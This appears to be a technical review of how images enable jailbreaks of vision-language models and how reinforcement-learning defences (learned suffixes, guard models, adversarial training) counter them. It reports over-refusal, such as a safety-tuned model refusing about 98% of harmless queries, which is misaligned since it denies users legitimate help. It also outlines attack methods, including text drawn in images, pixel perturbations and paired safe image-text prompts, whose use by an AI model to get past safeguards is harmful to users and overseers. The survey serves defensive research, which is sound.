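# Reinforcement learning as a defence against jailbreaks of vision-language models

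## How images open a model to jailbreaks, and how reinforcement learning trains a defence

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about what a camera shows. Developers train VLMs to refuse requests for harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get that help anyway. The harmful part of a request to a VLM can be in the text, in the image, or only in the combination of the two.

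The older defence is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, in this case refusals. Since 2024, several research groups have turned to reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces its own outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that earned higher rewards. The groups disagree about which model to use as the policy and what to reward.

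### How a picture reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, describe them as a visual module, a connector and a textual module. The visual module is an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. The connector converts those embeddings into the space that the language model uses for words, and it can be as simple as a single linear layer. The textual module is the language model itself. It takes the converted image and the user's text together and writes the answer. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, put this in two steps, with $x_v$ for the image and $x_t$ for the text:

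$$h_v = F_v(x_v), \qquad y \sim F_t(\mathcal{I}(h_v, x_t))$$

Here $F_v$ is the encoder, $\mathcal{I}$ the connector, $F_t$ the language model and $y$ the answer.

The language model has usually already had safety training on text when developers attach the encoder and train the connection between them. This training updated only the connector in MiniGPT-4, but both the connector and the language model in LLaVA, where the encoder stayed frozen. It teaches the model what images mean, but seldom which images call for caution. Gong and colleagues compared embeddings and concluded that the visual ones align with text in meaning but not in safety. An image of a harmful sentence conveys the sentence without triggering the refusal that the typed version would.

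In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea on LLaVA-1.5, then a leading open model. They paired each of 300 harmful questions with either an unrelated photograph or one that showed the subject of the question. With unrelated photographs, the attacks succeeded about 5.1% of the time for questions about illegal activities and 2.3% for hate speech. With related photographs, the rates were far higher. They explain that a related picture activates the part of the system trained on data without any safety examples, whereas with an unrelated one the response depends mainly on the language model's own training. This is plausible, but the experiment measured the model's answers, not its internal activity.

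In their larger tests, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to plain-text questions 41.01% of the time on average. The rate was 45.37% when the harmful phrase was moved out of the question and into a computer-generated picture of the subject, and 71.52% when the phrase appeared as written words in the image. For illegal activities, putting the words in the image raised the rate from 5.25% to 79.38%. The image's relevance therefore accounts for little of the average effect, and the model's ability to read accounts for much more. A generated picture may also convey the request less precisely than words do.

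These models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ran the same test on the newer Janus-Pro-7B and found that attacks using text in an image succeeded on 97.93% of the illegal-activity questions. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent models and describe cross-modal weaknesses that let attacks easily get past safeguards designed for one kind of input.

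### The attack families

In one family of attacks, the attacker adjusts the image's pixel values, often too faintly for a person to notice, until a harmful answer becomes more likely. Pixels suit this search because their values vary almost continuously, while text comes in discrete units that are hard to optimise. The attacker normally needs the model's weights to compute the adjustment, but without them can compute it on a similar model and use the altered image on the target. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this transfer method among the typical attacks on VLMs. Some perturbations are universal, meaning that one altered image works with many different requests.

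Drawing the request as text inside an image is much cheaper. It takes no optimisation and no access beyond the ability to send a query. Gong and colleagues reported an average success rate of 82.50% on six open models with this method. As a benchmark, FigStep measures how often a model complies with harmful requests that appear as text in an image, using 500 questions on 10 topics. (The authors named their question set SafeBench, a name that a later and different benchmark also uses.)

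MM-SafetyBench measures how often a model gives a harmful answer when a picture related to the question carries the harmful phrase. It has 5,040 image-text pairs in 13 scenarios. Averages over all 13 need some care because they combine requests for malware and fraud with five scenarios about political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial or health advice. In those five, LLaVA-1.5 (7B) already gave answers that counted as failures in at least 79% of text-only cases.

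Rewritten prompts are a type of attack that VLMs inherit from language models. The attacker leaves the image alone and disguises the request, perhaps as fiction or as an appeal to some good purpose. JailBreakV-28k measures whether jailbreaks written for text-only models also work on VLMs, with 20,000 such cases and another 8,000 that attack through the image. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, found that the text jailbreaks carried over to the ten open models they tested. It made no difference whether the accompanying image was blank, random noise or an ordinary photograph. A defence that inspects only images will miss these attacks. However, the success rates come from prompts selected for their effectiveness, since Luo and colleagues generated 89,940 prompts against eight language models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models.

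The hardest jailbreaks to screen for combine parts that are harmless separately. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) gives the example of a photograph looking down from a rooftop, paired with a request to encourage "exploring new worlds". Together they suggest a person at risk of suicide, and a cheerful answer could do real damage. The paper's benchmark, SIUO, measures whether a model responds safely when a safe image and a safe text have an unsafe meaning together. It has 167 cases written by people and 102 made with AI assistance, across nine domains. Azure's content filter classed 94.76% of the entries as safe, so a filter that scores image and text separately would flag very few of them. Of the 15 models tested, 13 responded safely less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, did so about 53% of the time.

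### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A VLM can fail by helping with a request it should have refused (harmful compliance) or by refusing a harmless one, such as a question about a dinosaur sculpture in a zoo (over-refusal).

The usual measure of harmful compliance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. A judge, normally another model, decides which answers are harmful. A lower ASR is better, but ASR does not measure whether a model is useful. A model that answers every message with an apology is useless but has an ASR of zero.

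So a second number has to accompany the first. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, define the over-refusal rate as the average of a yes-or-no refusal check over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of harmless image-query pairs:

$$\mathrm{ORR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(i,q)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathrm{Refuse}(i,q)$$

The model that always apologises scores 100% here.

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures over-refusal with 300 harmless image-text queries that contain something alarming at first glance. In some queries, the picture shows an apparent danger that is irrelevant to the question. Others show harm only to oppose it, as an anti-violence poster does, or invite a far-fetched reading. The web version of Claude 3 Opus refused 76.33% of the queries and Gemini Advanced refused 63.67%. Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that safer models tend to refuse more. The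 GPT models refused at most 8%, which suggests that this trade-off is common but not inevitable. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong.

Fine-tuning for safety can produce something close to the always-refusing model. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on VLGuard, a set of safety examples for supervised training. Its safety score on FigStep rose from 88.08 to 96.32 out of 100, but its refusal rate on harmless MOSSBench queries rose from 27% to 98.33%. Rong and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and a gentler fine-tuning run might have caused fewer needless refusals. Judged by FigStep alone, the fine-tuning would have looked like a success. SIUO helps prevent this mistake by reporting the rate of effective answers alongside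 the rate of safe ones.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Training by reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The policy receives an input, for instance an image and a request.
2. It samples an output. Sampling involves chance, so the same input can yield a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.
3. A scoring procedure turns the output into a reward.
4. An update to the weights makes well-rewarded outputs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less so.

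The reward can come from a judge or a rule. Zhao and colleagues use a language model as the judge, which reads the final answer and returns 1 if it is benign or 0 if it is harmful. Dai and colleagues use a rule. They label each training input by whether it calls for refusal, check the answer for stock refusal phrases, and give 1 if the behaviour matches the label. With such a rule, the training set should also include harmless inputs, for which refusals earn nothing, because otherwise the policy could earn full reward by refusing everything.

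*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which a coefficient scales each output's effect on the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the outputs come from a prepared dataset and the coefficient is always 1, so the model only learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the outputs come from the model being trained and the coefficient depends on the reward. It can be negative, so training can also push the model away from its own bad answers.

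Reward alone is a poor guide, since a policy can drift into strange or repetitive text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. For an input $x$ and an output $o$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R(o)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

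The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalised. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, and Rong and colleagues used 0.01. A high $\beta$ preserves the model's fluency and general skill, but also any existing flaws in its behaviour.

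### PPO and GRPO

The objective defines what to maximise but not how. For some years, the standard method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples an output, observes the reward, and subtracts the reward predicted by a second network, the value network, to get the advantage. PPO makes the output more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To limit how far one lucky sample can move the policy, it tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). Once that ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the rewarded direction, further movement brings no gain.

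The value network adds a lot of memory and compute because it is typically another copy of the language model, held in memory and trained alongside the policy. It is also hard to train because, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out, it has to estimate a value at every token when usually only the last token of an answer receives a reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and uses the group's own average as the expectation. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

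$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the output gets this same advantage. The rest looks like PPO. In the form that *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) gives, with $\rho_{i,t}$ for the ratio of new to old probability at token $t$, that token contributes

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

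The policy is trained to maximise the expected average of $L_{i,t}$, first over the tokens of each output and then over the $G$ outputs in the group. The clip, which comes from PPO, limits the policy's step, and $\varepsilon$ sets how far it can move.

GRPO saves memory, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run it with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a sample's advantage is meaningful only relative to the other samples for the same prompt. DeepSeekMath drew 64 outputs for each question, while Rong and colleagues drew eight.

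### Eight answers to one prompt

Suppose the input is a harmful request and the policy produces eight answers. Six refuse and earn 1. Two comply and earn 0. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6\times(1-0.75)^2+2\times(0-0.75)^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$$

Each refusal gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each harmful answer gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.73. The update pushes each of the two harmful answers down three times as strongly as it pushes each refusal up, because there are fewer of them in the group. The advantages sum to zero across the group (6 × 0.58 against 2 × 1.73), so the update moves probability from complying to refusing.

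If the request is harmless and the model again gives six refusals and two helpful replies, the rewards are reversed, so each refusal gets −0.58 and each helpful reply gets +1.73. Training on both harmful and harmless requests teaches the policy to tell them apart, provided the labels are correct.

If all eight answers comply with the harmful request, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Only the drift penalty remains, and it doesn't measure safety, so the policy learns nothing from the eight harmful answers.

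A weakly defended model often gets no signal because all the samples in a group comply. If the policy refuses a given prompt 1% of the time, the chance that all eight samples comply is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At a 10% refusal rate, it falls to 43%. A policy that refuses 99% of the time also gets no signal from 92% of its groups, but this matters less because it already behaves well on that prompt.

The usual remedy is a cold start, a short first stage of training that gives the policy enough skill to earn some reward. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their defender on example refusals and stopped early, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench from 67.26% to 42.82%. The defence was still poor, but it produced the mixed groups that GRPO needs, in which some responses earn more reward than others. Three rounds of reinforcement learning against a trained attacker then lowered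 the ASR to 2.98%.

They also ran the method without the cold start, keeping the total number of training steps equal. The ASR ended at 41.98%, about the same as after the brief supervised stage alone. On JailBreakV-28k it ended at 9.29% instead of 0.61%. The gap is large, but the experiment does not show that the defender's cold start accounts for it. The attacker also has a cold start, in which it practises on an undefended model, and their explanation of the result relies on the attacker's difficulty in earning any reward against a strong opponent.

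A policy that already refuses fairly often can do without the extra stage. Rong and colleagues start GRPO directly from Qwen3-VL models, which scored at least 84 out of 100 for safety on FigStep before GRPO, and use a fixed prompt to guide them through a safety check. In DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made the majority answer across samples correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of several samples was correct. It made the model produce good answers more often when it could already produce them. If refusals follow the same pattern, which would need testing, a model's first refusals must come from something other than reinforcement learning.

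### Where to put the policy

Zhao and colleagues use a small language model, GPT-2, as the policy. It reads the user's text and adds a short suffix before the prompt reaches the VLM. Other components clean up the image and text beforehand. The VLM itself never changes, and its answer determines the reward. Because the defender needs no access to the weights, the method can protect a commercial model that is reachable only through an interface. Guard models, which label a prompt or response as harmful or harmless, are also separate from the VLM. Dai and colleagues object that external modules struggle with sophisticated attacks and do not fix the weakness inside the VLM.

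Training the VLM itself answers that objection but requires access to its weights. In SafeGRPO, the policy is the model that talks to the user. It writes out whether the image, the text and their combination are safe, and then answers or refuses. Rules compare each verdict with a label and check that the final behaviour fits. This approach suits attacks in which the image and text look harmless separately but are harmful together, because the reward depends most on the verdict about the combination. However, training can weaken the model's general abilities, a risk that a suffix does not pose in the same way. The defence also depends on whether the rules reward safety or only the appearance of it.

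Dai and colleagues train the VLM against an attacker that also learns. They argue that jailbreak examples are scarcer and less varied than ordinary image-text data, so a defender trained on a fixed collection learns to resist the attacks in that collection. In SecTOW, a second VLM earns reward whenever its requests draw an unsafe answer from the defender. The defender then trains on the successful attacks, and the two models continue to take turns. This supplies new examples as the defender improves, but they cover only the attacks that this particular attacker finds, and an outsider who studies the finished defence may try others.

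## Defences placed in front of the model: learned suffixes and guard models

A company that builds a product on another firm's VLM usually reaches it through an API, which gives no access to the weights. The company can only change the model's inputs and check its outputs, which is the simplest reason to put the learned policy outside the VLM.

Developers who own the weights also have a reason to use an outside defence, because safety training can weaken a model's other abilities. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) lists creativity, helpfulness and reasoning as the abilities at risk, and proposes a separate guard model to avoid the loss. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds that safety training takes development time and compute, and that fixing a fault found later requires more training. Both papers cite earlier work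 for these drawbacks. The VLGuard-tuned model that refused almost every harmless MOSSBench query shows how severe the loss can be, though an outside guard can also deny users answers by flagging harmless requests.

### BlueSuffix: rewriting the prompt

Zhao and colleagues designed BlueSuffix for a defender who has no access to the VLM's internals and gets one chance to clean each prompt. They assume attackers prepare their prompts independently of the defence. A request passes through an image purifier, a text rewriter and a suffix generator before it reaches the VLM. Only the suffix generator is trained with reinforcement learning.

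The image purifier is an existing tool called DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It first adds random noise in a series of steps:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,x_{s-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_{s-1}$ is the image before step $s$, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\alpha_s$ sets how much of the previous image is kept. The network then removes the noise step by step. This process tends to erase an attacker's faint pixel changes, while the subject of the picture remains. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues give, the purified image looks almost the same as the original. Words drawn in the image would therefore probably stay legible, so the purifier should do little against an attack like FigStep. None of the six attacks in their tests, as they describe them, relies on words in the image.

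The text rewriter is a general-purpose language model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a fixed instruction to decide whether a question might hide a security or ethical risk. It returns the question unchanged if it finds no risk, and otherwise rewrites it so that another model will recognise the danger more easily and refuse. This stage makes a detection decision, although Zhao and colleagues say that BlueSuffix does not act as a detector of malicious prompts. In one of their examples, the rewritten prompt repeats the request and adds a warning that it may be malicious.

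The suffix generator, GPT-2, reads the rewritten text and produces a suffix of fixed length, which works as a hint or reminder to the VLM. Training runs as follows:

1. GPT-2 writes a suffix for a purified jailbreak prompt.
2. LLaVA-1.5 receives the purified image and the extended text, and answers.
3. GPT-4o judges the answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is benign and 0 if it is harmful.
4. PPO updates GPT-2, with the usual drift penalty.

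Zhao and colleagues used batches of 32 and stopped once the expected reward passed 0.95, after about 300 epochs.

They present the suffix as a defence that draws on both image and text, but GPT-2 never receives the image. The image affects training only through LLaVA's answers, and once training ends, two requests with the same rewritten text get suffixes from the same distribution whatever their images show. This limits the defence against jailbreaks whose danger lies only in the combination of image and text, like the rooftop example from SIUO. The suffix may still prompt the VLM to examine the image more closely, but it can't specify what is wrong.

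To support the cross-modal claim, Zhao and colleagues estimated mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one set of variables reduces uncertainty about another. On 50 prompt pairs, the image and text together shared 4.37 units of information with the output, and adding the suffix raised this to 4.47. This is weak evidence because, for a fixed set of outputs, adding an input variable can never lower the true mutual information. A small rise would be expected even from a suffix that ignored the image.

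### How well BlueSuffix worked

The main test used BAP, an attack that combines a universal image perturbation with a harmful request that ChatGPT has rewritten to be more effective. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, on MM-SafetyBench questions. The "safety prompt" is an instruction optimised to push a model towards refusal. Gemini's weights are private, so Zhao and colleagues computed the perturbed images on LLaVA and reused them on Gemini.

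| Target model | No defence | DiffPure alone | DiffPure and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.02 | 32.47 | 11.84 | 4.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62.26 | 22.83 | 16.07 | 9.37 |
| InstructBLIP | 58.48 | 25.25 | 19.29 | 6.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.98 | 2.73 | 2.92 | 0.47 |

BlueSuffix did best on every model, though it beat the strongest alternative by much less than it beat no defence. On Gemini, the image purifier alone stopped nearly all of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Gemini's stronger safety training. The Gemini result therefore shows that the whole pipeline transfers to a commercial model, but gives little evidence of what the learned suffix adds there.

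The suffix generator was also trained on BAP prompts from all 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench, so the main test uses the same attack and benchmark as the training. RedTeam-2K, a different set of 2,000 harmful queries, is a fairer test. On it, BlueSuffix cut BAP's success rate from 80.20% to 7.05% on LLaVA and from 52.95% to 2.50% on Gemini. MiniGPT-4 remained the most vulnerable, at 14.90%. It gave harmful answers slightly more often, at 16.95%, when given the same queries undisguised with an ordinary picture. A defence trained on elaborate jailbreaks may be slightly less effective against plain requests.

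Against four other attacks, two on pixels and two on text, the ASR fell to zero on every model. Three of these tests used 100 prompts and the fourth used 40. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of BAP that adapts to the defence, and it raised the ASR on LLaVA by less than one percentage point.

The target models date from 2023 (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP) and 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Flash). The results show that a small outside policy could protect weakly defended models of that period. A current model with better safety training has fewer failures for a suffix to prevent, and may respond differently to the same reminder.

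#### Which component does the work

Zhao and colleagues tested the components separately and together on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Gemini. The rewriter and the suffix generator were each effective alone and gave about the same protection. Using both lowered the ASR substantially further. Adding the learned suffix generator to the rewriter also gave more protection than adding the image purifier.

The rewriter occasionally turned a prompt into a stronger jailbreak than the original, even with image purification, presumably because a clearer and more detailed question is easier to answer. The other components compensate for this. The purifiers also help during training. A suffix generator trained without them still defended well, but it did more damage to answers to harmless prompts.

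None of these variants replaces the learned suffix with a fixed sentence of the same length, such as a reminder to check for harm. The ablation therefore shows that a suffix helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning rather than from having any suffix. The safety-prompt baseline is the closest comparison, but it has no text rewriter in front of it.

#### The cost to harmless requests

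To measure BlueSuffix's side effects, Zhao and colleagues paired 500 text instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following, with harmless images. GPT-4o then judged whether LLaVA's responses accurately addressed the prompts. With BlueSuffix, the share that passed (the benign passing rate) fell from 81.60% to 78.00%. The rate was 78.80% with DiffPure alone and 74.80% with the safety prompt alone. So BlueSuffix lowered the rate less than the safety prompt did, and it also blocked more attacks.

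The result is encouraging for everyday use, but it is weaker evidence about over-refusal because ordinary instructions seldom look dangerous. A question about a toy gun or an anti-violence poster would test the rewriter harder, since it is instructed to look for hidden risks. For each request, a diffusion model and a second language model also have to run before the VLM can start.

### GuardReasoner-VL: learning to explain a verdict

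BlueSuffix still relies on the VLM to refuse. A guard model instead classifies the prompt and the response, and leaves the operator to block whatever it flags. The protected VLM can be weak, strong or closed, and the guard's classification does not depend on the VLM's tendency to refuse.

Earlier guard models for images, such as Meta's LLaMA Guard 3 Vision, give a label without an explanation. Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-VL to write out its reasoning before giving a label, expecting this to improve accuracy and let a person check the decision. They used supervised training, then reinforcement learning.

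#### The data and the cold start

The training set has 123,096 samples, of which 63,799 are text, 13,267 are images and 46,030 combine the two. They come from existing safety datasets on topics from toxic chat to hateful memes. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, about five steps per sample. Its prompts supplied the correct labels and instructed it to reach them without mentioning that they had been given. The explanations therefore justify answers that were fixed in advance. The guard can still learn useful habits from them, but a fluent explanation from the finished guard does not prove that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

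Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on these examples. This cold start teaches the guard to reason in the required format.

#### Choosing and combining hard examples

They then ran the fine-tuned guard four times on every training sample and kept only the samples it got wrong every time. This concentrates training on mistakes, but it can leave GRPO with groups that contain no correct verdict to learn from. Drawing 16 outputs per sample, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces this risk. A guard with a 10% chance of a correct verdict gets all 16 wrong about 19% of the time, but at a 1% chance this rises to 85%.

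To add variety, Liu and colleagues joined pairs of hard samples by concatenating their texts and merging their images. They labelled a combined sample harmful if either original was harmful. These combinations make up 20% of the roughly 12,000 samples used for reinforcement learning. They train the guard to find one harmful item among harmless material, which is similar to detecting a harmful request that an attacker has buried in padding.

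The labelling rule assumes that combining two harmless parts gives a harmless sample. This will nearly always be true when the parts are joined at random, but the combined samples therefore cannot teach the guard about jailbreaks in which a safe image and a safe text become dangerous together.

#### GRPO with a shrinking limit

Liu and colleagues dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, to give the policy more freedom. They also replaced GRPO's fixed clipping limit with one that shrinks during training. At step $s$ of a run with $s_{\text{total}}$ steps, the limit is

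$$B_s = \epsilon\prod_{i=1}^{s}\frac{s_{\text{total}}-i}{s_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.2$$

Starting with a wide limit lets the guard try new ways of reasoning, and narrowing it later makes the guard's updates smaller and steadier. The formula shrinks the limit quickly. In a run of 100 steps, it would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11 by step 10 and to 0.02 by step 20, so the limit would be very tight for most of the run.

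#### A reward that depends on length

The guard earns half a point for each correct verdict, one on the prompt and one on the response, and nothing if its output breaks the required format. Call this score $r_{\text{safety}}$. The final reward also takes account of the length of the reasoning, $l$, which Liu and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{safety}} - 1}{\min(l,\beta)^2}$$

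If both verdicts are right, the numerator is zero, so the reward is also zero, its highest possible value. If one verdict is wrong, the numerator is −0.5. With the standard setting $\beta = 1$, reasoning of length 0.25 then gives a reward of −0.5/0.0625 = −8, while reasoning of length 0.5 gives −0.5/0.25 = −2. The penalty for a mistake is smaller after longer reasoning, which encourages the guard to reason for longer on cases it cannot yet solve.

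| Verdicts | Length 0.25, β = 1 | Length 0.5, β = 1 | Either length, β = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One wrong | −8 | −2 | −18 |
| Both wrong | −16 | −4 | −36 |

The parameter $\beta$ caps the benefit of longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues set it to 1/6 for GuardReasoner-VL-Eco, a version designed to use fewer tokens, so reasoning beyond a sixth of the maximum length brings no further benefit. The 7B Eco version used 180 tokens on average, compared with 208 for the standard version, and its F1 score, averaged over prompts and responses, was 77.22 rather than 78.33.

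The formula can give a worse answer a higher reward than a better one. With $\beta = 1$, an output that gets both verdicts wrong at length 0.5 earns −4, while one that gets a single verdict right at length 0.25 earns −8. In a GRPO group of these two outputs, the update would favour the worse answer. This happens whenever the entirely wrong output is more than about 1.4 times as long as the half-right one. In the training curves, the 7B guard did gain reward by lengthening its responses, although the final average of 208 tokens is not excessive. Removing the length term lowered the guard's accuracy in the ablation, so the flaw evidently did not outweigh the term's benefit.

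### What the guard's scores measure

Liu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags). The 7B guard's average score on eight benchmarks of harmful prompts, weighted by benchmark size, was 79.07, compared with 56.53 for the same Qwen2.5-VL model without the extra training and 48.03 for LLaMA Guard 3 Vision. On six benchmarks of harmful responses, the guard scored 77.58 and the untuned model 61.58.

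In the ablation, each stage contributed some of the gain. Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning beat fine-tuning on labels alone, and the complete model, after reinforcement learning, did best. Removing the combined samples, the shrinking limit or the length term made it worse, which supports the particular design of the reinforcement-learning stage. The gain of 22.54 points cannot all be attributed to that stage, because the untuned model had neither the 123,000 examples nor the cold start.

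The averages also exaggerate the guard's lead over text-only guards. A guard that cannot read images receives an F1 score of zero on the two benchmarks that contain them, which make up 48% of the prompt samples, so even a perfect text-only guard would average less than 52. GuardReasoner 8B, the text-only predecessor, averages 41.77 with the zeros included, but on text alone it scores 81.09, slightly above the new guard's 79.88. The zeros are correct, since a text-only guard offers no protection against a harmful picture, but they are not evidence that the new guard reasons better. A text guard given written descriptions of the images would be a more informative comparison.

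A larger concern is that much of the test data resembles the training data. The image benchmark is a held-out fifth of the image collection used for training, and four others (ToxicChat, AegisSafetyTest, WildGuardTest and SPA-VL) are the test portions of datasets whose training portions were used to train the guard. These five benchmarks supply 85% of the prompt samples. On the other three, weighted in the same way, the 7B guard averages 75.6 and the untuned model 63.4. The lead falls from about 23 points to about 12, which is still a clear improvement, but these three benchmarks contain only text and don't test performance on images.

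Later tests fill part of that gap. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7B guard on LLaVAGuard, a set of unsafe images, and HoliSafe, a set of image-text pairs. Liu and colleagues list neither among the guard's training sources. The guard scored 70.09 on LLaVAGuard and 74.40 on HoliSafe, so its ability to judge images carries over to unfamiliar collections.

#### Harmful content and jailbreaks

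Most of these benchmarks test whether a guard can recognise harmful content, which is a different skill from recognising a jailbreak. A user who uploads a hateful meme may only want to know why people find it offensive, while a jailbreak can pair a harmless picture, such as a bottle of cleaning fluid, with a question that makes the request harmful.

LLaMA Guard 3 Vision is designed to check conversations about images. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues gave it images without a conversation, it classified every one as safe and scored an F1 of zero on three benchmarks. Its accuracy still averaged 64.2%, because many of the images were safe. The guard was not designed for this task, so its F1 score is little evidence of how it would handle a jailbreak. For the same reason, a high score on image moderation doesn't show that a guard can handle jailbreaks.

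Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guard may do poorly against some attacks outside the benchmarks, such as instructions hidden in the environment of a computer-using agent. An F1 score also doesn't measure how many harmful answers a guard prevents, since the VLM behind it would have refused some harmful requests anyway.

### Extending the guard to video and audio

A guard for still images that checks a video frame by frame can miss dangers that depend on the order of the frames. Each frame of an assembly tutorial might look innocent even though the whole sequence shows how to build a weapon. Transcribing speech also loses information, such as a threatening tone or background sounds. Zhu, Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner-Omni to handle these cases directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images, video and audio, on 181,000 samples covering all four.

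They kept the two-stage method but changed several parts of it. A large teacher model writes the reasoning, a judge model checks it for gaps and inconsistencies, and the teacher revises the faulty steps. As before, the teacher receives the correct labels before it writes the reasoning.

The rule for selecting hard examples is better suited to GRPO, which needs groups containing both right and wrong answers. The fine-tuned guard answers each training sample eight times, and only samples with mixed results are kept.

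The new reward penalises length only when both verdicts are correct:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - 0.4\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\,L-250)}{250}\right) \quad \text{if } R_{\text{acc}} = 1$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the output, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ gives half a point per correct verdict. If either verdict is wrong, the reward is $R_{\text{acc}}$, and a badly formatted output earns nothing. A fully correct answer earns 1 if it has 250 tokens or fewer and about 0.70 if it has 500. It earns more than 0.6 at any length, while a half-right answer earns 0.5. This fixes the ranking problem in the earlier reward, where a worse verdict could score higher because of its length.

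#### Results by type of input

The 7B version of GuardReasoner-Omni averaged an F1 score of 86.39 on prompts across 24 benchmarks. The table compares it with GuardReasoner-VL 7B and Qwen3-Omni, a general model of about 30 billion parameters not specially trained as a guard.

| Type of prompt | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 80.03 | 76.85 | 81.99 |
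| Image | 76.13 | 47.43 | 92.42 |
| Video | 68.96 | 45.35 | 81.18 |
| Audio | n/a | 83.59 | 86.00 |

The average gain on images combines uneven results across datasets. Almost half of the image samples come from SPA-VL, where the score rose from 77.41 to 99.63, but the new guard had trained on other samples from that dataset. The new guard scored slightly worse than its predecessor on VLGuard (75.24 against 77.87) and about the same on LLaVAGuard. The best evidence of real progress is the rise from 74.40 to 92.58 on HoliSafe, which is not among the listed training sources.

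For video, the older guard had to judge 16 separate frames, and a video counted as harmful if the guard flagged any of them. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of handling video directly with any benefit of better reasoning. GuardReasoner-Omni roughly matched a specialised detector on the violent-footage dataset XD-Violence, scoring 95.86 against 95.92. It scored only 57.94 on SafeSora, which pairs videos with text.

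The audio average also combines very different scores. On two of the five audio benchmarks, both models scored above 99, so there was almost nothing left to gain. On MuTox, a test of toxic speech in many languages, the new guard scored 45.43, better than Qwen3-Omni's 35.19 but too low to rely on.

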